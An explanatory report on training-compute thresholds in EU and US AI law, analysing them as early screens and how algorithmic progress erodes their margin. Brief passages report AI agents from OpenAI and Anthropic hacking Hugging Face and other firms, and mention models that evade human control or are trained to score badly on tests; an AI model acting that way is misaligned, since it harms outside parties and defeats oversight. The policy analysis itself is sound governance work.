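# Training-compute thresholds in AI law as early screening triggers

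## What the EU and US thresholds measure and require

A compute threshold is an amount of computation used to train an AI model above which the developer takes on extra legal duties, such as notifying a regulator or testing the model for dangerous abilities. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set the American threshold at 10^26 operations. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, has one at 10^25, a tenth of the American figure. Compute thresholds are attractive partly because a developer can work out the computation before the model exists, and so before anyone can test it. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) therefore recommends using them as an initial filter that is easy to apply and picks out models for closer study.

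### Counting operations

A large language model consists of billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, a computer runs text through the model and adjusts the parameters to improve the model's predictions. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format AI chips use.

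This total is different from a computer's speed, which is the number of operations it performs per second. Heim and Koessler give the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, whose top speed is 312 trillion FLOP per second. At that speed, it performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. Roughly 53,000 such chips would reach the EU threshold in a week, and a tenth as many would reach it in ten weeks, using the same training compute at a tenth of the speed.

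Developers have two common ways to estimate the total. One starts from the model:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the word fragments into which developers cut text. The 6 arises because each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model processes a token and about four more when the computer works out how to adjust it. "Active" matters for models that use only some of their parameters on any one token. The other method starts from the hardware:

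training compute = number of chips × peak speed × time × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips reach in practice.

Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that Meta released for download in July 2024, can illustrate both formulas. It has 405 billion parameters, all of them active, and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The first formula gives 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. For the second, Meta reported about 30.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, which peak at about 989 trillion FLOP per second, and utilisation of around 40%. That gives 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP. The estimates differ by about 15%, but both are well above the EU threshold and well below the American one.

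### From operations to abilities

The case for regulating an operation count rests on scaling laws, which relate training compute to a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2020 that loss fell roughly as compute to the power of −0.05, provided the developer split the compute sensibly between a larger model and more data. Ten times the compute therefore cuts the loss by about 11%. Lower loss has tended to come with better performance on practical tasks, but this link is looser than the one between compute and loss. Heim and Koessler note that some abilities appear to arrive in jumps while loss declines smoothly, and that performance on a few tasks has worsened with scale before recovering.

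A scaling law holds for a given way of training. As methods and data improve, algorithmic efficiency rises, meaning developers need less training compute to reach a given capability. If efficiency doubles, a capability that once took 10^25 FLOP takes 5 × 10^24, so a model can have it and stay under the EU threshold. Cheaper hardware doesn't change the number of operations needed to train a given model, but it lets more developers afford to cross the threshold. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the number of operations a dollar buys on machine-learning chips doubles about every 2.1 years. At the optimistic rental prices they assume, the chips for a 10^26 FLOP run cost about $70 million in 2024, and those for a 10^25 FLOP run cost about $7 million.

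Post-training follows the main training run, which is called pre-training. It includes fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and behaviour that scores well is reinforced. Post-training can improve a model's abilities far out of proportion to the operations it uses. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such enhancements can bring benefits equivalent to up to 5 to 20 times more training compute. Two models with the same operation count can therefore differ considerably in ability.

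### The Executive Order and the state laws

Executive Order 14110 applied to "dual-use foundation models", broadly capable models that could pose serious risks to security or public health. Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence, to have the Commerce Department collect reports from companies developing these models. The companies had to report any current or planned training, how they protected the model weights (the trained parameters, which anyone who steals them can run), and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm. The order did not require companies to get a licence or to hold back a model with bad test results.

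The reporting threshold was 10^26 operations for most models and 10^23 for those trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA or protein sequences. A specialised biology model can help someone design a pathogen even if it was trained with far less compute than a general language model, so a single threshold of 10^26 would have missed it. A separate duty, based on speed, covered owners of computing clusters able to perform 10^20 operations per second. At full utilisation, such a cluster would need about eleven and a half days to perform 10^26 operations.

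All these numbers applied only until the Commerce Department defined its own technical conditions for reporting, which the order required it to do and to update regularly. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule that would have required quarterly reports and kept the 10^26 threshold, but it never finalized the rule. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, which ended the reporting duties.

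Two state laws still use the 10^26 threshold. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers developers who have trained, or begun to train, a general model with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a transparency report when they release such a model and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Hochul signed in December 2025 and the legislature then amended to resemble California's law, uses the same compute and revenue thresholds but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

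### The EU's presumption

The AI Act has two tiers of rules for general-purpose AI models, which it defines as models able to do a wide range of tasks. The lower tier covers all such models. Their providers, the companies that put them on the EU market, must have technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) place a model in this tier if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language or can generate images or video from text.

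The upper tier is for models with systemic risk. Under *Article 51*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, a model enters this tier if it has "high impact capabilities", and the law presumes that it does once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The legal test is therefore whether a model has these capabilities, and its training compute is evidence that it does. The Commission can also change the threshold and designate models that fall below it.

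Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". This standard is relative, and the European Commission says in its guidelines that it expects the level to change as capabilities increase. But the threshold for presuming that a model has such capabilities stays at 10^25 floating-point operations until it is amended. As the most advanced models improve, more providers of models above the threshold will be able to argue plausibly that their models are far less capable than the most advanced ones.

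*Article 52*, in the European Commission's text, requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the compute threshold, or of learning that it will. Since companies budget their computing in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main training run begins, and to send the notification then if the estimate is over the threshold. The notification contains the figure, to two significant digits, and the method used to calculate it. With the notification, the provider may argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, for example by showing that its measured or forecast benchmark scores are well below those of the leading models. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It cannot argue that its safeguards have removed the risk, since in the Commission's view a model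 that needs safeguards still belongs in the systemic-risk tier.

*Article 55*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets out the duties. Providers must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level. They must also report serious incidents without undue delay and protect the model and the hardware it runs on against intruders. Apart from security, the article prescribes few specific safeguards, and what a provider must do about a risk depends largely on what its own assessment finds. Most large developers rely on a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. According to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed it, and Meta has not.

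These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026. It can now demand information and access to a model, order a provider to reduce a risk, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled, as it explains in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Models on the market before August 2025, including Llama 3.1 405B, have until August 2027 to comply.

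A Commission official told Soares in July that the AI Office, which does this work, had only 145 staff, 38 of them on its AI safety team. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reported in early December that investigations of the two companies, which would be the office's first big cases, could open within the month over AI agents that had hacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face and three other firms.

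### Which operations count

A training-compute threshold also needs a rule for which computation counts, and the EU's rule is broad. Recital 111, part of the AI Act's explanatory preamble, refers to cumulative computation, which includes every activity meant to enhance the model before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The European Commission's guidelines give the details. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

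Their general rule is to count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. If a developer has another model write 100 practice examples and keeps the best 10, the operations used to generate all 100 count, unless the data is publicly accessible. Safety testing does not count, because it adds no ability, and neither do failed experiments that taught the staff something but did not improve the model. Providers may also leave out the compute used to train a "parent" model whose outputs they use to teach a smaller one, a technique called distillation. This exclusion is generous, because the smaller model can gain much of its parent's skill while most of the compute behind that skill goes uncounted.

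Estimates need only be accurate to within 30%, so a provider could in good faith report 8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold, for a model that actually took 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP to train.

Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pre-training compute. They argued that scaling laws relate performance to pre-training compute, so a cumulative total lacks comparable evidence. They also considered fine-tuning compute too small to matter, usually about 1% of pre-training compute and at most about 14% in the large models they knew of. Finally, developers, often at other companies, fine-tune the same model repeatedly, so each new version would require another measurement and perhaps another report.

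The last of these worries has turned out to be manageable. Under the guidelines, a provider's later work on a model counts as part of the same model, and the compute it uses is added to the model's total. Another company that modifies the model becomes a provider in its own right only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The argument that post-training compute is small has become weaker. Even at 14%, post-training would lift a pre-training run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP over the EU threshold, and developers now rely much more on reinforcement learning and model-generated data.

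Heim himself co-wrote *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025), a report for the Commission's Joint Research Centre whose position was closer to the EU's rule. The report found that the link between pre-training compute and capabilities had weakened, and it proposed counting by default all computation that directly contributes to parameter updates in the deployed model. Neither approach counts inference compute, the computation a finished model uses when someone runs it, so the time a model spends reasoning before it answers does not affect its total.

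## How a compute threshold works as an early screen

Heim and Koessler treat an operation count as an indirect indicator of danger rather than a measure of it, because training compute predicts loss, loss predicts capability, and capability predicts risk. Each of these correlations is imperfect. Apparent jumps in ability weaken the link between loss and capability, but they come partly from how people score abilities. When maths answers are scored only as right or wrong, models can get steadily closer to right answers over several generations and then appear to learn mathematics all at once.

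Risk depends on many things outside the model. A model that finds software flaws helps companies patch them and criminals exploit them, and which group it helps more can change. Risk also depends on how many criminals there are, how skilled they are, and how well hospitals, banks and governments can cope with an attack.

Training compute is linked to risk through three loose correlations, so the overall correlation can be much weaker than any one of them. Suppose, for illustration, that each were 0.8. In a simple linear model where each quantity affects only the next, the correlation between compute and risk would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51, and compute would explain only about a quarter of the variation in risk. This arithmetic shows why Heim and Koessler call training compute a "very crude proxy" for risk.

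### Why start with a crude measure

They still prefer compute as a first test, for six reasons. Compute roughly tracks risk, and a developer can calculate it cheaply. It is hard to game, because with a given training method a developer who cuts compute gets a worse model, whereas a developer can train a model to do badly on a particular test. Developers can estimate compute before training starts, so they can protect the model from theft during training. Outsiders such as cloud companies can check it without seeing the model's design or data. Finally, compute tracks cost, so a high threshold spares start-ups and universities.

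Outsiders mostly cannot check the compute figure yet. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), all the regimes it examined, including those of the EU and the US, rely on figures that developers report themselves, and none has an independent technical way to verify them.

Heim and Koessler rated compute against ten other measures. Four of the eleven show the trade-off:

| Measure | Tracks risk | Easy to measure | Hard to game | Known before training | Outsiders can verify |
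|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Medium | High | High | Yes | High |
| Capability evaluations | Medium to high | Medium | Low to medium | No | Medium |
| Risk estimates | High | Low | Medium | Yes | Medium |
| Number of users | High for some risks, low for others | High | High | No | Medium |

From this they conclude that the cruder a measure is, the cheaper and easier to reverse the duties it triggers should be. Notifying a regulator costs a developer little. Testing costs more, but it provides information that the operation count lacks. Compute can also justify some precautions, such as guarding the model weights, provided the developer may drop them if the tests show they are unnecessary. Decisions about lasting safeguards should wait for a better measure, such as a capability threshold, which is based on what a model can do when tested.

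Heim and Koessler make an exception for thresholds so high that they affect only a handful of rich companies. They think compute alone could then justify heavier duties, such as requiring the largest cloud providers to check who their customers are. They also consider the EU's duty to mitigate systemic risks compatible with their scheme, as long as the code of practice lets the required measures depend on a model's evaluation results.

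### A comparison with contaminated sites

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses a screen of this kind at hazardous waste sites, and Heim and Koessler cite it as a precedent. A site can contain too many contaminants to study each one closely, so EPA's *Ecotox Thresholds* (1996) gives threshold concentrations for many common ones. For copper in fresh water of standard hardness, the threshold is 11 micrograms per litre. If the highest reading at a site is 8, the assessors generally drop copper from the ecological assessment. If it is 20, they investigate further, for example by checking whether the copper is widespread or confined to a few spots. The reading of 20 does not measure how much harm the copper does, and the EPA does not use the 11-microgram level as a cleanup standard.

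The EPA deliberately makes its screen cautious. Assessors compare the highest reading, not the average, with the screening level, and for some chemicals in sediment the agency set that level at the lower end of a 95% confidence interval instead of at the central estimate. According to its page *Ecological Soil Screening Level*, the agency derives soil screening values to avoid underestimating risk, and requiring a cleanup based on these values alone "would not be technically defensible".

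This is the division of labour that Heim and Koessler want for AI, but the EPA has much better evidence for its numbers, which are based on toxicity tests. No comparable set of tests supports the AI thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26. The EPA's preferred water criteria require at least eight short-term toxicity tests, on organisms from eight different families, and three long-term ones. Its *Guidance for Developing Ecological Soil Screening Levels (Eco-SSLs)* (2003) bases its levels for wildlife on doses at which researchers observed no harmful effect. Where the agency had too few data, as for reptiles and amphibians, it set no level and warned that the existing ones might not protect those animals.

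### The screening margin

The caution built into a compute threshold can be written as a ratio, the screening margin:

M = (training compute at which danger first appears) / (threshold)

If M is greater than 1, developers reach the threshold before they train a dangerous model, so the regulator gets some warning. If M is less than 1, a dangerous model can stay below the threshold.

An engineer's safety factor has the same form. It divides the load at which a structure fails by the greatest load it should have to carry. A cable that breaks at 50 tonnes and never carries more than 10 has a safety factor of 5. The engineer knows the 50 because someone has pulled samples of the cable until they broke. For a compute threshold, only the denominator is known. Nobody has measured the numerator, so M can be worked out only for an assumed danger point:

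| Assumed danger point (FLOP) | M at the EU threshold | M at the US threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^24 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 10^26 | 10 | 1 |
| 10^27 | 100 | 10 |

The margin can also be expressed as time. Heim and Koessler report that training compute grew about fourfold a year. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes about 20 months. If training methods stayed the same, an M of 10 would therefore give regulators about 20 months between the first model to cross the threshold and the first dangerous one, while an M of 1 would give them no warning.

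There is probably no single danger point. Writing malicious software and helping to design a pathogen may require very different amounts of compute, and the relevant figure for each is the lowest amount any developer can achieve. A large M also protects people less directly than a strong cable does. It brings a model to the regulator's attention early, but the tests may still miss the dangerous ability, or the developer may release the model anyway.

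### Where the thresholds stood in 2024

If the thresholds are conservative screens, lawmakers should have placed them below a suspected danger point, but neither law names one. The Executive Order described dangers, such as models that make it easier to build biological weapons or that evade human control, but did not connect them to an amount of compute. The AI Act compares models with one another. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a later paper by Pistillo, Van Arsdale, Heim and a fourth co-author, lists the amount of compute that corresponds to "future systems of concern" among the questions for further research.

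Heim and Koessler distinguish thresholds above, at and below the frontier (the largest training runs of the day), which in July 2024 they put at 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. A threshold above the frontier covers only future models, which may have abilities nobody has seen before, but it may miss models that are already risky. A threshold at the frontier also covers the leading existing models and lets governments check what developers report about them. They say only a threshold below the frontier, then 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP, provides a large "margin of safety", but it is also the most likely to burden companies whose models turn out to be harmless.

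The American threshold was above the frontier, since no developer had officially reported a model above 10^26. The European threshold was at the frontier, since one model available in the EU, Inflection-2, had officially passed 10^25, and outside estimates put a few others above it, including GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. Neither threshold was therefore in the position that Heim and Koessler classify as cautious.

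The evidence available at the time gives a rough lower bound on M. Pistillo and colleagues put 10^26 at about five times the training compute of GPT-4, so GPT-4 used about 2 × 10^25. Some developers of models at this level had reported finding no dangerous capabilities. If they were right, and if models trained in similar ways were similarly safe, the danger point was above 2 × 10^25. M was then more than 2 for the EU, but for the US it was only known to be more than 0.2. Under the US threshold, a company could have trained a model with four times GPT-4's compute without having to report it, and nobody knew whether such a model would be safe.

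AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic have since hacked outside companies, so the danger point for at least that kind of attack can be no higher than the training compute of the models behind those agents.

The frontier has also moved. If the fourfold yearly growth continued after July 2024, the range that Heim and Koessler gave for the frontier would now be about 3 × 10^26 to 3 × 10^27, and both thresholds would lie below it. That would not make either threshold more cautious, because M depends on the amount of compute at which danger begins. A rising frontier only means that more models exceed the thresholds.

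### A buffer for post-training

After a regulator has chosen a threshold, post-training can lower the amount of training compute at which models become dangerous. Heim and Koessler advise regulators to judge models by the finished products people use, such as ChatGPT, rather than by the pre-trained model, which accounts for existing post-training techniques. For future techniques, they suggest an optional buffer of "an order of magnitude or so". With that buffer, a regulator who thought finished systems became dangerous at 10^26 FLOP would set the threshold at 10^25.

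Whether a factor of ten is enough depends on how large future gains are. The 5- to 20-fold gains that Heim and Koessler cite come largely from *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, by Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023). For each technique, they estimated how much more training compute a model without it would need to perform as well as a model with it. Toolformer, for instance, is a fairly small language model that its developers taught to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of mathematics and factual knowledge, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain was more than 20-fold. The extra training added only about 0.1% to Toolformer's operation count.

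If a new technique improves a model as much as multiplying its training compute by g, the danger point falls by a factor of g and the margin falls from M to M/g. If the margin starts at 10, a fivefold gain reduces it to 2, while a 20-fold gain reduces it to 0.5, so a model can reach the danger point before it reaches the threshold. Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues surveyed gained more than fivefold, and some gained more than 20-fold. Training a model on carefully cleaned scientific text and then taking a majority vote among its answers produced a combined gain of more than 2,000-fold on two mathematics tests.

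However, these figures make the buffer look weaker than it is. The largest gains are on narrow tasks, and the same combination of cleaned data and voting gave a gain of a little over sixfold on two broader science and engineering tests. Developers also had all these techniques by 2023, so a regulator who judged finished products in 2024 had already counted many of them, and the buffer had to cover only later gains. Heim and Koessler expected those to be incremental and doubted that post-training would let a model match one pre-trained with orders of magnitude more compute.

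That forecast is less reliable for techniques that also use more inference compute. Some of those in the survey made a model up to 100 times as expensive to run, or more. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares existing regimes and finds none that bases a duty on inference compute, although it still calls training thresholds a useful "pre-screen". Pistillo and colleagues estimate the gains from current post-training methods at 5- to 30-fold. They also suggest that models whose weights anyone can download may need a lower threshold for some duties, because other people can keep improving them and the developer can't withdraw them.

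### Hooker's objection

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, argued in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that compute thresholds were likely to fail. She wrote that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changing fast, so a fixed threshold will soon be at the wrong level. She also pointed out that no government had explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26 rather than another figure.

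Much of Hooker's evidence comes from small models that outperform large ones. Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, does better than Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models, the best scores for models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Hooker credits better data and training techniques, many of which add few or no operations.

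The Falcon example is weaker when the models are compared by training compute instead of parameters. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developer used about 3.5 trillion. Estimating compute as 6 × parameters × tokens gives about 7 × 10^23 FLOP for Llama and 3.8 × 10^24 for Falcon. Falcon had more than 20 times the parameters but only about five times the compute. That Llama outperforms Falcon with a fifth of the compute is still good evidence for Hooker's view, but it is a much smaller exception than the parameter counts suggest.

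Hooker's other main argument is that justifying a threshold requires forecasting which abilities appear at which scale, but scaling laws are reliable only for predicting loss. Many abilities improve irregularly as models grow, and researchers often fit their curves to fewer than 100 models. She acknowledges that some abilities are more predictable, such as writing code, where performance has followed a fairly predictable curve over ten orders of magnitude of compute. But a regulator worried about biological weapons can't assume that the relevant skills follow a similar curve.

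In a paper replying to Hooker, Heim and Koessler granted that she raised relevant challenges, but wrote that her essay "lacks nuance" about the features of compute, the purpose of a threshold and the content of the laws. They think the proxy can be crude because better tests follow. Hooker objects, for example, that two models can have the same operation count when only one has had safety training. But a first filter should select both models, because the later evaluations can tell them apart. Heim and Koessler also expect the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually, which would give regulators time to respond.

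The exchange did not settle the disagreement. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) cites the two papers on opposite sides of a question and finds a "clear lack of consensus" on it.

### False alarms and misses

Heim and Koessler's reply works well when the threshold catches a harmless model, because the evaluations can reveal the error and the developer can ask for relief. But if a dangerous model stays below the threshold, the law does not require the evaluations that would expose it. The European Commission can designate such a model, but first it has to find out about it. The fact that compute is a crude proxy therefore strengthens the case for a low threshold, similar to the EPA's cautious levels for contaminants.

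The Executive Order's separate threshold for biology models shows both errors. Hooker notes that the model xTrimoPGLM exceeded it by a factor of six without seeming clearly more dangerous than earlier models. A developer could also avoid the threshold by keeping biological sequences below half of the training data. The model would then face only the general threshold, which is a thousand times higher.

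How low to go depends on what each error costs. Scrutiny of a model is worthwhile if

p × b > c

where p is the probability that the model is dangerous, b is the harm that scrutiny would prevent if it is, and c is the cost of the scrutiny. Suppose that evaluating a model and reviewing the results costs €5 million, and that catching a dangerous one prevents €5 billion of harm. Scrutiny then pays for itself if more than one model in a thousand is dangerous. When the possible harm is this large, a regulator should accept a great many false alarms to avoid one miss.

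The calculation assumes that someone examines each model properly, and a low threshold makes that harder. Pistillo and colleagues counted more than 200 models above 10^23 FLOP, compared with two in 2017, while Heim and Koessler knew of only a handful above 10^25. A safety team of 38 people could study a handful of models closely but would have to skim 200. That would lower b for every model, and the regulator might overlook a dangerous one even though its developer had reported it as required.

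## How better algorithms shrink the margin

A screening margin shrinks as training methods improve. Developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computation, so the danger point falls while the threshold stays where lawmakers put it. If the compute needed for a capability falls by a factor of g each year, a margin that starts at M is M / g^t after t years. It reaches 1 when g^t = M, which gives

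lifetime of the margin in years = log M / log g

From then on, a developer can train a dangerous model without crossing the threshold.

| Starting margin | g = 2 | g = 3 | g = 10 | g = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 years | 0.6 years | 0.3 years | 0.2 years |
| 10 | 3.3 years | 2.1 years | 1.0 years | 0.6 years |
| 100 | 6.6 years | 4.2 years | 2.0 years | 1.1 years |

Raising the starting margin from 10 to 100 only doubles how long it lasts, and a small margin disappears quickly. In 2024, experience with GPT-4 showed only that the EU's margin was more than 2. At g = 3, a margin of 2 would have lasted less than eight months.

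The formula assumes that g is constant and that the same capability stays dangerous. But progress is uneven, and defences change. If banks and hospitals learn to patch their software faster, a hacking skill that was dangerous last year may do little harm this year, and the margin for that skill grows again.

### Estimates of the yearly fall

Nobody has measured g for a dangerous ability. Researchers measure it for text prediction or for benchmark scores, and their results differ widely.

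The usual starting point is a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, based on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports their finding that the pre-training compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This means g, the factor by which the compute needed falls each year, is about 2.7, usually rounded to 3, with a range from 1.8 to 6.3.

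*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) investigates which inventions produced these gains. The team trained small language models, changing one technique at a time, and measured how much compute each version needed. Most techniques saved less than half the compute, and the share saved was about the same at every scale tested. The main exception was the Transformer, the network design that has underpinned language models since 2017. Its predecessor, the LSTM, needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformer to predict text moderately well, and 29 times as much to predict it better.

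The Transformer's advantage is about 350-fold when extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, an amount taken as typical of notable models in 2023. A 2022 correction to how developers split compute between parameters and data contributes another factor of 3.7, and everything else contributes 2.6. Together these multiply to a gain of about 3,400-fold over eleven years, or 2.1-fold a year. The estimate extrapolates a long way from tiny models and leaves out improvements in training data.

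Better data may reduce the compute needed for training more than better training recipes do. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on different combinations of publicly available recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. Together they improved efficiency by a factor of only 1.57 a year, but the largest run used 10^19 FLOP, a millionth of the EU threshold, so the results may not hold for models near the threshold.

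Estimates based on recent benchmarks are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined 38 benchmarks into one capability scale covering 179 models. Among the most capable models, capability at a given amount of compute rose by 0.297 points a year. Multiplying compute by e, or about 2.7, raised capability by 0.168 points. A year of better algorithms was therefore equivalent to multiplying compute by g = e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. The 0.168 comes from only three families of Meta's Llama models, and the plausible range for g is 1 to 50. The estimate is 4 using Llama 2 alone and 20 using Llama 3.1 alone.

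The highest estimate is of how fast the compute needed to match an existing model's capability falls. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) used models from 2023 to 2025 and their scores on an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each of a series of scores, Scher fitted a line through the models that reached it with less training compute than any before them. The required compute fell by a median of 16-fold a year. An average using weights Scher chose gave 57-fold, which the title rounds to 60.

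Estimates from individual scores ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold, and some lines were based on two or three models. Newer models may also do well partly because developers trained them for such tests. Scher's overall estimate is lower, at 20-fold, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 200-fold.

Ho (2026) reviewed most of this evidence in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* and called it "pretty shoddy". Ho's best guess for all training, including post-training, was 10, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50.

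| Estimate | What it covers | g | Lifetime of a tenfold margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Small pre-training runs, 2019–2025 | 1.6 | 5.1 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 2.1 | 3.1 years |
| Ho and colleagues in 2024 | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 2.7 | 2.3 years |
| Ho and colleagues in 2025 | Benchmark performance of the most capable models | 6 | 1.3 years |
| Ho in 2026 | All training, best guess | 10 | 1.0 years |
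| Scher | Catching up, 2023–2025 | 16 to 57 | 0.8 to 0.6 years |

### Why the estimates differ

Much of the spread comes from measuring different things. The three lowest estimates cover only pre-training, so they leave out reinforcement learning, which has driven much of the recent progress. Catching up is also easier than inventing, because a follower knows the goal is attainable, can copy published methods and can train on the leader's outputs. For a compute threshold, the catch-up rate matters most once a dangerous model exists, because it determines how soon someone can build an equivalent below the threshold.

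If the biggest algorithmic gains appear only in large training runs, developers confined to small runs benefit less from progress. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses an earlier version of the Transformer experiments to estimate that, with compute fixed at 10^18 FLOP, efficiency doubled about every 13 months instead of every 7. It concludes that a fixed cap on training compute would remain effective longer than a threefold yearly decline in compute requirements suggests. This is less reassuring for the EU threshold, which is ten million times higher than 10^18, because a developer training just below it can get most of the gains that come with scale.

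The 2024 estimate is also statistically weak because it assumed that all developers were equally efficient at any given date. Ho now accepts a critic's point that this could have inflated the growth rate as much as ninefold. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) contradict the assumption in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* Even after they allowed for release date and developer, a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would have needed 41 times as much compute to match one at the 90th. A regulator who calculated a tenfold margin from an average model could therefore have no margin against an efficient one.

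### A capable model below the EU threshold

DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, shows what such efficiency can do. DeepSeek (2024), in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, gives the model 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active on any one token, and 14.8 trillion training tokens. Its pre-training compute was therefore about

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

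DeepSeek-V3's pre-training used a third of the compute set by the EU threshold. Post-training would have had to use twice as many operations as pre-training to lift the model over it. Llama 3.1 405B, released five months earlier, was well above the threshold, with about 11.5 times as much compute. Yet DeepSeek's base model beat it on most benchmarks, especially in mathematics and coding. Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, found a similar ratio in chip-hours, with 2.8 million for DeepSeek-V3 and 30.8 million for Llama.

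An 11.5-fold gain in five months would be about 350-fold over a year, which is far too high a rate. Llama was an unusually inefficient starting point because it uses all its parameters for every token. But later DeepSeek models improved considerably while staying below the threshold. Scher cites an estimate of 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025, which is about a fifth of GPT-4's compute. The model scored 65.9 on Scher's index, compared with 21.5 for GPT-4.

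A model can therefore outperform others that the law presumes to pose systemic risk without triggering the presumption itself, though this does not make the DeepSeek models dangerous.

### Gains that the operation count misses

Distillation can sharply cut a model's counted compute, since the EU excludes the parent model's compute. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled language model that kept 97% of its parent's capabilities for 3% of the training compute. This roughly 33-fold saving would exceed a tenfold margin. However, distillation needs a capable parent, so it mainly spreads abilities that a larger model already has.

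The EU counts compute used for reinforcement learning, but that figure can understate how much the training adds to a model's capabilities. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that the methods behind reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, let developers cut pre-training compute roughly tenfold without losing performance. In its illustration, a model that needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training could be matched with $20 million of pre-training and the same post-training. This tenfold reduction equals the entire buffer that Heim and Koessler suggested for future post-training.

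OpenAI's models fit this pattern. GPT-5, released in August 2025, outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, although Epoch AI thinks it very likely took less compute to train. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and achieved 18 months of improvement through post-training alone.

This undercounting may be temporary. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase this kind of post-training compute tenfold every four months. If it started at 1% of pre-training compute, it would equal pre-training compute after eight months and make up a large share of the total.

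A model below the threshold can also rival a larger model that answers at once by using more inference compute, either to think for longer or to try a problem many times. The cost may not deter criminals. Scher cites an experiment in which language models produced working software exploits for about $24 each. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell 5- to 10-fold a year, and attributed about a threefold yearly fall to better algorithms.

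### First appearance and later spread

Large developers use the compute that better methods free up to train more capable models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that training compute for the most compute-intensive models is growing about fivefold a year, and that the largest runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP. A new danger may therefore appear first in a model well above the threshold, and only later in models below it.

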